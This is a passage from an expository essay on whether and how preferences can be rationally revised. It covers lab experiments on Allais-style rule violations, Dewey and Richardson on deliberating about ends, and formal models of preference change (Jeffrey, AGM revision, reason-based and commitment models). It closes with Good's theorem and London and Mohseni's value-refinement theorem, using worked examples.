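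Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran the classic experiment in 1974 with 29 people. According to Dietrich and colleagues, 59% made the Allais choices at first. These participants then read Savage's argument against those choices, attributed to a fictional Dr S, while the others read an argument for them, attributed to a fictional Dr A. When allowed to reconsider, most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. The sample was too small for statistical conclusions, and the choices were hypothetical.

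In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied what people do when their choices break rules they had already accepted themselves. Their 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. The participants first saw six rules, in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries, and decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Finally, they saw each case in which they had broken a rule they had selected, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

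On average, about 85% of participants selected each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". Only about 10% selected these. But people were no better at following the rules they had selected. They broke those rules 30% of the time and the rules they had not selected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

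The next table shows how they responded to the conflicts. The percentages are shares of violations, not of people, and the small remainder in each row covers other responses.

| Rule the person selected and broke | Violations | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
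| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The Allais choices violate branch independence. This rule requires that if two gambles share a possible result, replacing it with another in both doesn't change which gamble a person prefers. In 12 of the 22 violations, the participant ended up changing the choice, as Savage did, but 22 is a small number of cases.

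Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The share of conflicts left unresolved rose from 31% at the first opportunity to 40% at the last, perhaps because some participants were tired, though the rise could also be chance. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants who broke independence changed their choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. The figures for the opposite of independence were almost the same, 31% and 22%. This similarity is hard to explain if people changed their choices because they saw the merit of independence.

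Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed the laboratory data so that people with many violations did not count more. Participants were clearly readier to change their choices to fit a sensible rule than its opposite in only two cases. The first was transitivity. The second was the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. The second result also appeared, more weakly, in a new sample of 451 people. Bayle and colleagues found no clear difference for independence or branch independence, possibly because so few people had selected the opposite rules. They also cite a recent experiment in which people kept violating independence after reading Savage's argument, as Slovic and Tversky's participants had. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules, even when someone points them out.

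The results also depend on how researchers present the rules. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, worried that absurd opposites make ordinary rules look better than they are. They left the opposites out and tested four rules on 237 people in Bonn, using lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. For example, a person who chose the option with better odds overall might find out that the other would have paid €30 when theirs paid nothing. Only 40% selected branch independence, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory.

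At the end, participants reviewed all their choices, whether or not these had broken a rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person finally endorsed the rule and changed their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person finally rejected the rule and kept breaking it. About 70% of the clear cases were intentional and 30% were mistakes. The 70% figure is probably too high, because someone who had never selected the rule and clicked through the review without changing anything would count as breaking it intentionally.

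Other evidence favours revision. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them which of their answers were inconsistent, and let them reconsider. The students' answers became more consistent with almost all the axioms.

These experiments suggest that people often change a choice when they see that it conflicts with a simple rule such as transitivity. The evidence about the sure-thing principle, the rule Savage cared most about, is mixed. Even if it all pointed one way, it wouldn't settle whether the principle is correct unless we accept Gilboa's definition. Savage thought the principle had a status like that of a law of logic, and people's failure to be persuaded by a proof doesn't refute the proof. The experiments do show that Savage's response is only one of several that people have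 after reflection.

### Deliberating about ends

Choices between lotteries are a narrow test, because everyone in these experiments presumably wanted more money. People also reflect on what they want for its own sake. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey argued that people can't judge an end properly until they know what reaching it would require and what else it would bring about. He called the goals that guide people "ends-in-view" and compared them to hypotheses. A person forms a goal in response to some lack or trouble, works out what pursuing it would involve, revises it accordingly, and learns from the result whether it was worth having.

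Dewey discussed Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. After a house burns down with pigs inside, the owners taste the meat and love it, and villagers start burning down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey thought the story absurd because the villagers value the pleasure of eating apart from what it takes to produce it. In the same way, someone who dreams of a big house in the country may stop wanting it after learning that living there means driving three hours a day.

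A follower of Hume can accept all this. The villagers still love the taste of pork after they have counted the houses they lose for it. They just no longer prefer it to having a house, because they also want somewhere to live. Dewey's argument shows that nobody should fix on an end before looking at the means, but not that reasoning can change what a person wants for its own sake. Elijah Millgram went further in *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991). He argued that learning what the objects of one's desires really are can show that they are incompatible, and that rationality then requires revising the desires. He also treated paying attention to pleasure as a way of finding out what is desirable in itself.

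Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), concentrated on ends that are too vague to act on. Suppose Wallace and Kiesewetter's person, who wants to succeed in a career and be loyal to friends, is hiring, and a friend who isn't the best candidate applies. It is hard to know what scale to use to weigh loyalty against success. Richardson's alternative is to *specify* one of the ends by adding detail about what, when, how or for whom. The person might decide that loyalty means helping friends with one's own time and money, not an employer's. The person then helps the friend with other applications, and the two ends no longer conflict.

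Richardson required the specified end to be a version of the original, so that anyone who achieves the new end also achieves the old. "Be loyal to friends who are useful to me" might meet this condition, but a person also has to ask whether the new end fits the rest of what they care about, including why loyalty mattered to them. To answer that question, Richardson relied on a form of reflective equilibrium among ends.

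Before the friend applied, there may have been no fact about whether the person's idea of loyalty covered jobs. Several specifications could fit everything the person had wanted up to then, and each would lead them to want different things for their own sake in future. If they choose between these specifications for reasons, they are reasoning about ends, even though the reasons come from other things they care about. Humeans may say instead that the person is only discovering what they already meant by loyalty, or choosing a means to it, and in some cases that is right.

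### Prejudice, rival end points and endless revision

Richard Brandt, who proposed the test of cognitive psychotherapy, complained that reflective equilibrium only reshuffles a person's prejudices. Millgram notes in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* that others have called it "reprehensibly conservative". The worry also applies to preferences. A man who doesn't want foreigners as neighbours may tell himself that he just likes quiet streets, and so use a respectable principle to justify his prejudice.

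The method gives him some chance of finding this out. If he is happy on a noisy street where everyone was born nearby, the principle doesn't fit. He might then admit that he dislikes foreigners, and his attitudes would be in narrow equilibrium. Huckleberry Finn could also reach a narrow equilibrium, by turning Jim in. The wide form is more demanding, because the man has to ask what his dislike rests on and listen to the arguments against it. If he believes that foreigners bring crime and finds out that they don't, the dislike may fade, or it may survive. Defenders of the method can say that all reasoning has to start from some attitudes, and that a person who threw them all out would have nothing left to reason with. This is a good reason to start from existing preferences, but it doesn't assure us that a person who starts with bad ones will end up with better ones.

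Reflection can also lead people to different preferences. Savage might have settled on the riskier option both times, or joined Allais in rejecting the principle, and been just as coherent. Rawls never assumed only one equilibrium. Having several is a serious difficulty for justice, since people have to live under shared institutions. It matters less for preferences, because two people can reasonably want different lives. It is still awkward if *one* person could reach different equilibria depending on whether they happened to see a list of odds or a table of tickets. They can look at the problem both ways and see whether they notice something in one version that they missed in the other. If they don't, they have no grounds for thinking that their final preference is the only one reflection could support.

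A further objection is that the process may never end. Rizzo and Whitman (2018), in *Rationality as a Process*, point out that a person with only twenty preferences would have to check 190 pairs for consistency, then all the groups of three, four and so on, while new experiences keep arriving. They reply that nobody needs to finish. They see rationality in how people respond to inconsistencies, and think it often makes sense to leave one alone when fixing it would take more effort than it is worth. They borrow an example from the economist Philip Wicksteed, in which someone lies awake half the night, too cold to sleep but unwilling to reach for a blanket. If it gets cold enough, the person will reach for it. Similarly, people tend to notice and repair the conflicts that harm them most. This works less well when the harm comes late or falls on somebody else. The woman in an earlier section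 who never saves for retirement may not feel the effects of her inconsistency until it is too late to fix them.

### Does reflection discover a preference or make one?

In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, Hill (2008) argues that people often have no complete and stable ranking of what they want, and that it is rational not to have one. They construct preferences when they need them, whereas economists have usually treated preferences as facts that a choice reveals. Hill thinks constructing preferences is a mistake only in special cases, such as preferring a treatment that cures 80% of patients to one that fails to cure 20%.

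People certainly discover some things through reflection. No utility function fits both Allais choices, and that was true before Savage noticed it. People can also discover what they have wanted for years. If Ines realises that she takes overtime to avoid her father, she has learned something that was already true of her. Reaching the same answer from different starting points, and with the problem described in different ways, is a good sign of discovery.

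By that test, Savage did not simply discover a preference. He preferred the safer option in Offer 2 when he thought about tickets, but still felt drawn to the larger prize when he thought about the odds. One participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment said that the choices that broke the rules had been the hardest to make, and changed them all to follow the rules. This person probably had no firm preferences about those choices to begin with and used the rules to form them. The same is true of someone who decides what loyalty requires in a case they had never considered.

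Parfit would add that we can also discover facts about what is worth wanting. If he is right, Ines might discover that her father's company is worth having. But she would then have learned something about his company, and would still have to form a preference for it.

So reflection discovers some preferences and makes others, and what a person already cares about constrains how it makes them. Version 2 of the common view does not apply to a preference of this second kind until the person has made it. A follower of Hume can accept this and still hold that coherence is the only standard for making a preference well.

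## What rules should a change of preference obey?

If coherence is the standard for forming preferences well, it should also limit how they change. The least controversial changes result from new beliefs. For example, a new forecast can reverse the first walker's preference about the umbrella even though the walker wants to stay dry as much as before.

In 1977 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such changes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Suppose a person learns that A is true and learns nothing else. Then for any prospect X:

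new value of X = old value of (X and A)

If the walker learns that it will certainly rain, leaving the umbrella takes on the value that leaving it in the rain already had, which is 0, and taking it keeps the value 5. What the walker already preferred on the supposition of rain therefore fixes what the walker should prefer on learning of it. Someone who believes the forecast and reacts by leaving the umbrella has made a mistake, unless something else changed too. (When the news falls short of certainty, as a forecast of an 80% chance of rain does, the person keeps the old values for rain and for no rain and changes only their weights.)

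The rule also covers new beliefs that have nothing to do with means and ends. For example, a person may stop wanting to win a trip to Florida after hearing that the weather there will be terrible, even though winning the trip has no effect on the weather.

Information can also change preferences in a way that Jeffrey's rule doesn't cover. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses all interest in social events after learning from a letter that a loved one has died. The news changes what the person wants without making parties a worse means to anything they wanted before. Jeffrey's rule holds the value of every fully described outcome fixed, so it can't account for this change.

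### Could all tastes be stable?

Some economists have denied that we need changes of preference to explain behavior. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. If they are right, fundamental preferences do not change, so rational people never revise them.

Stigler and Becker's main idea is that people use most goods, along with time and skill, to produce the things they really want. They explain what looks like an acquired taste for good music as an increase in the listener's skill. Suppose a beginner needs three hours of opera to get as much enjoyment as an experienced listener gets in one. Practice then reduces the time needed for the same enjoyment, and people choose more of something when it takes less time to produce.

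People use heroin to produce euphoria, and each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose a dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and only 4 a year later. A user who now settles for 8 units needs two doses. Heroin use has doubled and euphoria has fallen, but the user's taste for euphoria has not changed. Stigler and Becker treat fashion as a way of producing social distinction, which last year's jacket no longer provides. They treat advertising as a source of beliefs, true or false, about what a product will do for the buyer.

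"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum", by Stigler and Becker, accepts that nobody can prove directly that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, but defends this as the more productive assumption. An economist who may appeal to changing tastes can explain anything, whereas one who has to find a change in prices, incomes or skills can turn out to be wrong. Their account predicts, for example, that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will barely reduce its use by addicts, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce it a lot. They don't explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and say they would welcome an explanation from any discipline.

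Strohmaier and Messerli reply that building a model with stable tastes does not show that the people it describes have stable tastes. They argue that if preferences are brain states, and heroin interferes with the brain, it would be surprising if the drug left every fundamental preference unchanged. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a defender of stable tastes can say that heroin damages the brain's capacity for euphoria but not the desire for it. Their other examples, such as children's physical maturation, are harder for the defender to explain. When an adolescent becomes interested in romance, it is implausible that they already wanted it at six and lacked only the skill to produce it.

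Strohmaier and Messerli also doubt that assuming stable tastes makes explanations simpler. To keep the heroin user's tastes fixed, Stigler and Becker must assume a hidden commodity, a stock of capital for producing it, and a demand that hardly responds to cost. Such assumptions can be as ad hoc as assuming that the user's tastes changed.

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) criticise a more general strategy, which describes outcomes so finely that every apparent change of taste becomes a response to information. Learning tends to rule possibilities out for good, so it does not explain well why someone switches back and forth between two preferences as the surroundings change. The strategy also requires that people have given some probability in advance to everything they later learn, so they can never have been unaware of a possibility. Finally, it keeps tastes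 simple but makes the mind implausibly complicated, because people need beliefs and preferences about a vast number of finely described outcomes.

These arguments convince me that fundamental preferences sometimes change, but Stigler and Becker's explanations are still useful. As Strohmaier and Messerli admit, it is too easy to explain any puzzling behaviour by a change of preference, and someone who attributed every new style of jacket to changing taste would overlook the competition for status.

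### Changing as little as possible

When a person's fundamental preference changes, their other preferences may no longer fit with it. One way to repair them comes from the AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. On this theory, a person who accepts a new belief should give up enough old beliefs to avoid contradiction, but no more. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson applied the idea to preferences in 1995.

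Suppose Amir is deciding where to live and ranks Athens over Bergen and Bergen over Cork. By transitivity, he also prefers Athens to Cork. Then he spends a summer in Cork and comes to prefer it to Athens. If he keeps his other two preferences, he has a cycle, with Athens over Bergen, Bergen over Cork and Cork over Athens. Leaving ties aside, three rankings of the cities contain the new preference and avoid the cycle:

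| New ranking | Old preference that survives | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Cork, Athens, Bergen | Athens over Bergen | 2 |
| Bergen, Cork, Athens | Bergen over Cork | 2 |
| Cork, Bergen, Athens | none | 3 |

The rule of minimal change eliminates the last ranking but leaves the other two tied. The tie matters because Bergen comes last in one and first in the other. Amir needs another way to decide which old preference to give up.

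Hansson marks some alternatives as "loosened", so that preferences about them change first. This decides between the two rankings that tied. If the summer made Amir think better of Cork, Cork is loosened, and he should move it from the bottom of his list to the top. If the summer made him think worse of Athens, Athens is loosened, and he should move it from the top to the bottom.

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, propose ranking the old comparisons by importance. Amir starts with his new preference for Cork over Athens, then goes through the old comparisons between neighbours on his list, from most to least important, and keeps each one unless it would create a cycle. If Athens over Bergen matters more to him than Bergen over Cork, he ends up with Cork, Athens, Bergen. If Bergen over Cork matters more, he ends up with Bergen, Cork, Athens. If they matter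 equally, he gives up both and is left preferring Cork to Athens, with no view about Bergen. If his original list had included a fourth city, Dublin, at the bottom, it would have stayed there, because no preference about Dublin conflicts with the new one.

The procedure resembles Sen's suggestion that people rank their own rankings, and Haret and Wallner say they are following his lead. They leave it to Amir to decide which comparisons matter more, and ask only that he be consistent. If he once gives up preferring Bergen to Cork so that he can keep preferring Athens to Bergen, he should do the same when another new preference forces the same choice. They prove that if a person's revisions meet four conditions of this kind, one can always describe the revisions as following a single ranking of the comparisons.

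The proof needs a restriction on which pieces of new information a person combines. Suppose that Amir ranks Athens, Bergen, Cork and Dublin in that order, and that comparisons further down the list matter less. If he comes to prefer Dublin to Athens, he keeps Athens over Bergen and Bergen over Cork, and gives up Cork over Dublin. But if he comes to prefer both Dublin and Cork to Athens, he can't keep the first two comparisons together, so he gives up Bergen over Cork. He then keeps Cork over Dublin, although it matters less, because it fits with the rest.

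Strohmaier and Messerli report three reasons from the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff for changing one's preferences as little as possible. Revising preferences takes mental effort, people may have worked hard to form the ones they have, and stable preferences help people to plan and to remain recognisably themselves. These reasons are sensible for someone like Ines, who has thought carefully about how to spend her time, but weaker for someone who picked up their preferences by accident and has never examined them. When one preference changes, such a person may do better to rethink the rest.

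### When different reasons come to matter

The AGM approach takes a new preference as given, while Dietrich and List try to explain where it comes from. In their model, people prefer an option because of its properties, but only some properties motivate a person at any one time. The model also includes a ranking of combinations of properties, which they call the weighing relation. A person prefers one option to another when the motivating properties of the first rank higher than those of the second.

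Their example is a choice among four cakes, which may be sweet or not and healthy or not. The person ranks the combination of sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. The following preferences result:

| What motivates the person | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet and healthy; plain and healthy; sweet and unhealthy; plain and unhealthy |
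| Sweetness only | the two sweet cakes, then the two plain ones |
| Health only | the two healthy cakes, then the two unhealthy ones |
| Neither | all four equal |

Suppose someone choosing between cakes cares only about sweetness until an attack of gallstones makes health matter too. Before the illness, this person prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the plain, healthy one, and afterwards the preference is reversed. It changes because a property that didn't matter to the person before now does. The weighing relation stays the same, and the person may have known all along which cakes were unhealthy.

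The model can also explain temporary changes. A man who is trying to stop drinking may stay out of a bar because he expects the attractions of wine to sway him once he is inside. Money can have a similar effect. Dietrich and List cite Richard Titmuss, who compared unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States and suggested in 1970 that payment can make people lose sight of the good they are doing. In a later paper, *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), Dietrich and List let properties of the situation count as well as properties of the option, so that a person might decline a slice of cake because it is the last one on the plate.

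The philosopher Schwarz points out that decision analysts have long used a similar framework, multi-attribute utility theory, in which people ultimately care about combinations of properties. Dietrich and List's model is distinctive because it allows the list of properties that count to change while the weighing of them stays the same.

This limits how preferences can change. For instance, if a new property begins to motivate someone, it should not affect their preference between two options that both lack it. Suppose a shopper prefers a sweet cake to a plain one, and neither is organic. If the shopper starts to care about organic food and nothing else changes, they should still prefer the sweet cake. Dietrich and List prove that, given a wide enough range of possible motivations, a person's preferences fit a single weighing relation exactly when they meet this condition and the person is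 also indifferent between options with the same motivating properties.

### Experience against commitment

Strohmaier and Messerli want to explain why the same experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. In their main example, Doyle and Paris are medical students who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die. They already knew that patients die, and neither learns anything relevant about medicine or physics. Afterwards Doyle switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine.

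The explanation is that Paris is more *committed* to her preference. Commitment is how hard a preference is to change, as opposed to how strong it is. A fickle lover may desperately want one person today and another by the weekend. Most people, by contrast, would make little effort to have $1,010 in the bank instead of $1,000, but reversing that preference might take conversion to a religion that values poverty.

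In the model, an experience has a content, which is the preference it suggests, and an intensity. The patient's death suggests preferring physics to medicine, with an intensity of 7. Doyle's commitment to preferring medicine is 6 and Paris's is 8. Two rules then apply:

1. If a person's preferences change, the new ranking is the one that fits the experience and abandons the least total commitment.
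2. The change happens only if the intensity of the experience is at least as great as the commitment it would abandon.

Doyle changes his preference because 7 is more than 6, and Paris keeps hers because 7 is less than 8.

The first rule also breaks ties of the kind that Amir faced. Suppose his commitments are 5 to Athens over Bergen, 3 to Athens over Cork and 2 to Bergen over Cork. Moving Cork to the top abandons the last two, a total commitment of 3 + 2 = 5. Moving Athens to the bottom abandons the first two, a total of 5 + 3 = 8. Amir should therefore move Cork to the top, but only if his summer there had an intensity of 5 or more. An intensity of 4 would change nothing, even though his commitment to Athens over Cork is only 3, because he can't give up that preference without giving up another.

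The second rule is meant as advice as well as description. If something as minor as a paper cut during a philosophy class could make a student prefer a different degree, few students would finish one. Strohmaier and Messerli connect this point to Bratman's view that people need stable plans to achieve anything complicated.

### How the models compare

The table compares Jeffrey's rule with the three models of deeper change. It omits Stigler and Becker's account because on their view there is no deeper change for a rule to govern.

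| Model | What sets off the change | What limits it | Which changes count as irrational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | new information | what the person already preferred on the supposition that it was true | those that don't fit the new belief |
| AGM-style revision | a new preference, taken as given | consistency and the importance of the old comparisons | those that leave a cycle or give up more than they need to |
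| Reason-based model | a shift in which properties motivate the person | a fixed weighing of properties | those that fit no single weighing |
| Commitment model | an intense experience | the person's commitments | those that follow too mild an experience or abandon too much commitment |

The AGM approach leaves out the most because it deliberately sets aside the source of the new preference. Haret and Wallner assume that the new preference has authority and always overrides the old ones it conflicts with. If Amir turned against Athens because of a bad dream, their procedure would revise his other preferences just as it would if he had a good reason, because it has no way to reject the new preference and keep his old list.

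The reason-based model explains more about the source of a change, but psychologists must still explain why one property begins to motivate a person and another stops. The model also rules out some changes. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a student who counts a lot of mathematics as a drawback in any course. Medicine has a great professor and little mathematics, while physics has a lot of mathematics and no great professor. Whichever of these properties motivate the student, physics never ranks above medicine. The model therefore cannot describe someone who learns to love mathematics, because that would change the weighing relation itself, which the model holds fixed.

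Strohmaier and Messerli add that Dietrich and List haven't really explained changes in fundamental preferences, because the weighing relation looks like a deeper preference. Dietrich and List accept that it can be read as a stable preference among options as the person perceives them. On that reading, their model is closer to Stigler and Becker's than it first appears. Both keep an underlying preference constant and explain surface changes by changes in something else, which is what motivates the person for Dietrich and List, and prices and incomes for Stigler and Becker.

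The commitment model allows any preference to change, but it is hard to test. Unless researchers can measure commitment separately, they can always say that Doyle changed because his commitment was low and that Paris didn't because hers was high. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest surveys, and using the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience as a rough measure of its intensity, but concede that accurate measurement would be very difficult. The model also doesn't explain gradual change well. A hundred dull lectures, each with an intensity of 1, would never overcome Doyle's commitment of 6, though boredom does drive students out of medicine. One could say that each lecture lowers the commitment a little, but Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what raises and lowers commitments.

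Intensity is also a poor guide to whether a change is reasonable. Savage reversed his preference in the second Allais choice after looking at a table of lottery tickets, which was presumably not a very intense experience. If he had good grounds for the change, they lay in the argument. A terrifying flight might put someone off flying for life without giving them any reason to think flying is dangerous. The second rule would allow this change as long as the terror outweighed the commitment.

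A follower of Hume can accept nearly all of these limits, because most of them extend the demand for coherence from a person's preferences at one time to how those preferences change over time. MacIntosh's requirement that new preferences grow out of old ones without working against them is similar. None of these limits would stop a person from coming to prefer something worthless through small, orderly steps.

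Dietrich and List's model also allows a stronger kind of criticism. One can add a standard for which properties *ought* to motivate a person, or for which ways of weighing them are acceptable. By such a standard, a manager who prefers the best applicant only because she is his niece would have the right preference for the wrong reason, and a manager who weighed family ties above competence would be weighing the properties badly. The model can represent many such standards, from self-interest to utilitarianism, but it can't show which is correct. Anyone who uses it to call a change of preference irrational in this stronger sense still has to settle the dispute between Hume and Parfit about where reasons come from.

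## Does it pay to refine one's values before acting?

A person can obey every rule about how preferences should change and still wonder whether examining them is worth the time. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, argue that even someone whose preferences are already consistent can often expect to gain from value refinement, which means drawing finer distinctions among one's options and finding out how much one values each. Their main theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 result about ordinary information.

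### Good's theorem

Good proved that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice and often raises it. For example, when the chance of rain is 60%, the first walker takes the umbrella, with an expected utility of 5. If a perfectly reliable forecast is available for free, the walker will take the umbrella when it predicts rain and otherwise enjoy a dry walk without it. The expected utility before hearing the forecast is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.

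Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof as a comparison between two quantities. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the things a person might learn, then:

- value of choosing now = max over acts of [sum over k of P(Eₖ) × EU(act, given Eₖ)]
- value of learning first = sum over k of P(Eₖ) × [max over acts of EU(act, given Eₖ)]

The expected value of learning before acting can't be lower than that of acting at once, because someone who learns first can still choose the same act whatever they learn. It is higher if no single act is best whatever they learn. If a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella would put the chance of rain at either 55% or 70% after looking at the sky, they would take the umbrella in both cases and gain nothing by looking.

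Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if one based on less evidence is equally correct relative to that evidence. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of the theorem in the 1920s, in a note published sixty years after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, as another forerunner.

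In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the proof assumes several conditions. One is that gathering the information must not affect what is at stake. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The person must also be certain to update their beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Schwarz adds the case of someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, but would prefer the biography once they knew who the villain was. This person has good reason to refuse a free plot summary.

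Good's theorem can also fail in Jeffrey's decision theory, which London and Mohseni use, because that theory values an act partly for what it is evidence of. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. She offers you a look inside before you choose. Whatever you saw, you would take both boxes, so agreeing to look is evidence that the opaque box is empty. On Jeffrey's theory, you should therefore refuse to look. London and Mohseni avoid such cases by assuming that the decision to refine is not itself evidence about anything else.

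Skyrms also shows that the theorem doesn't require outside observation. It still holds when a person simply thinks about a subject and hopes for an insight, provided they trust the coming change of mind. Trust here means that, supposing they will end up 80% confident of something, they are 80% confident of it now. London and Mohseni extend the idea from beliefs to values.

### Splitting an act in two

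Decision theorists usually take a person's options as given. In London and Mohseni's model, an option is a coarse description that covers several more specific acts, which the person has not yet told apart. Refining an act A means splitting it into two versions, A₁ and A₂, and finding out how much the person values each.

Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities that the person will assign to the two versions after thinking about them, and let p be the probability they will then give to A₁, supposing that they do A without choosing a version. The person doesn't yet know any of these numbers, but has expectations about them. London and Mohseni make two assumptions about those expectations. The first is that the present value of the act equals its expected value after refinement:

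U(A) = E[p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₂]

Under the Refinement Reflection Principle, a person who expects to think better of A after reflection should think better of it already. The second assumption is that the person is uncertain how the act will divide, so the two versions may differ in value. Formally, the probability that u₁ = u₂ is zero.

Now suppose that A is the best option the person currently has, and that V′ is the value of the best alternative. The theorem is that

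E[max(u₁, u₂, V′)] > U(A)

The larger of two unequal numbers is greater than a weighted average of them. By the first assumption, the expected average is what A is worth now, so the person expects the best option after refinement to be worth more than the best option before it.

Suppose Leila is thinking of volunteering at a hospital, which she values at 10. Her best alternative is an evening class, which she values at 9. Volunteers either sit with patients or help in the office. Leila is sure that one of these jobs would be worth 14 to her and the other 6, but she doesn't yet know which. If she signs up without thinking about which she would prefer, she is equally likely to end up in either job, and expects 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 6 = 10. If she thinks about it first, she will find out which job is worth 14 and ask for that one. She can therefore predict a gain of 4 over signing up without thinking,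 even though she can't predict which job she will ask for.

She may be less certain than this. If each job independently has an even chance of being worth 14 or 6, there is a three in four chance that at least one is worth 14. Otherwise both are worth 6, and she would take the evening class, which is worth 9. She then expects 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 9 = 12.75, a gain of 2.75. The two jobs may turn out to be equally good here, which the second assumption rules out, but the argument only requires some chance that they differ.

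Leila gains only if she both finds out which job she would value more and can choose it. If the hospital assigned volunteers to jobs at random, she would still expect 10, even if she knew which she would value more. She would also expect 10 if she knew about the two jobs but picked one without working out which she would value more. The guarantee also applies only to refining an option that is currently best. If she refined the evening class into versions worth 9.5 and 8.5, she would have no reason to change her plans.

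### When to stop

Leila could go on refining after choosing to sit with patients, by asking whether she would prefer children or old people, and then mornings or evenings. London and Mohseni assume that each refinement has the same cost, c, and that the expected gains shrink steadily toward zero. Another refinement is then worth making as long as its expected gain exceeds c. Once one refinement fails this test, all later ones will too.

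Suppose that each refinement costs Leila 1.5:

| Refinement | Expected gain | Total gain minus total cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2.5 |
| Second | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 1.5 |

She should stop after the second refinement. If each refinement cost 5, she should not start. London and Mohseni's formula has her stop after the first, but this seems to be a numbering error, since the rule they give in words has her stop after the second. The rule implies that people should think longer when the stakes are high, when thinking takes little effort, or when they are very unsure what they want.

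The gains from reflection don't always shrink. A first distinction may be worth only 1 but lead to a second worth 6. If the effort of making each one takes away 2, making both gives a net gain of 3, but someone who follows the rule won't make the first.

The person also has to estimate the gain from distinctions they haven't yet drawn. London and Mohseni think people already have rough expectations of this gain, because they expect to learn more from thinking about a new problem than a familiar one. That is plausible, but people who have overlooked a possibility can also misjudge what they learn. Galanis (2015) shows in *The value of information under unawareness* that information can have negative value for such people. Quiggin (2016) defines a separate value for becoming aware of overlooked possibilities in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, and finds that the larger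 this value is, the smaller the value of information.

### Conflicting values

London and Mohseni also apply refinement to people who care about several things and don't know how to weigh them. Suppose Omar is deciding whether to tell a friend that her business plan won't work. He cares about honesty and kindness, and scores his options on each:

| | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 3 | 7 |
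| Tell her | 8 | 2 |

If kindness has weight w and honesty has weight 1 − w, telling her scores 8 − 6w and saying nothing scores 3 + 4w. Omar should therefore tell her if kindness has less than half the weight. But he may have no idea how much weight it has, or may doubt that the two values can be compared at all.

He then notices that he could tell her at a dinner party or in private. On reflection, he gives the dinner party 7 for honesty and −4 for kindness, and a private talk 9 for honesty and 8 for kindness. The averages are still 8 and 2, as the first assumption requires when the two versions are equally likely. But the private talk is now better than every other option on both scales, so he can choose it without deciding how much kindness matters.

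Refinement may not settle Omar's choice. If the private talk scored 9 and 4 and the dinner party 7 and 0, the averages would be the same, but saying nothing would be kinder than talking in private. Refinement would still help a little, because the private talk would be the better choice unless kindness had more than two-thirds of the weight.

London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of resolving a dilemma completely if the person's expectations allow for an option that is best on every scale. This does little more than restate the assumption, and it doesn't show how often such options turn up. It is still a useful reminder to look for one before making a trade-off. This kind of refinement also differs from Richardson's proposal for deliberating about ends, because Omar finds a better way of being honest without having to change or clarify his idea of honesty.

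The main theorem assumes that a person can put a definite value on each act, so it may be less help to people with unresolved values. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. A person who can't say how much volunteering is worth to them therefore can't assume that a similar guarantee applies.

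### Sharing an orange

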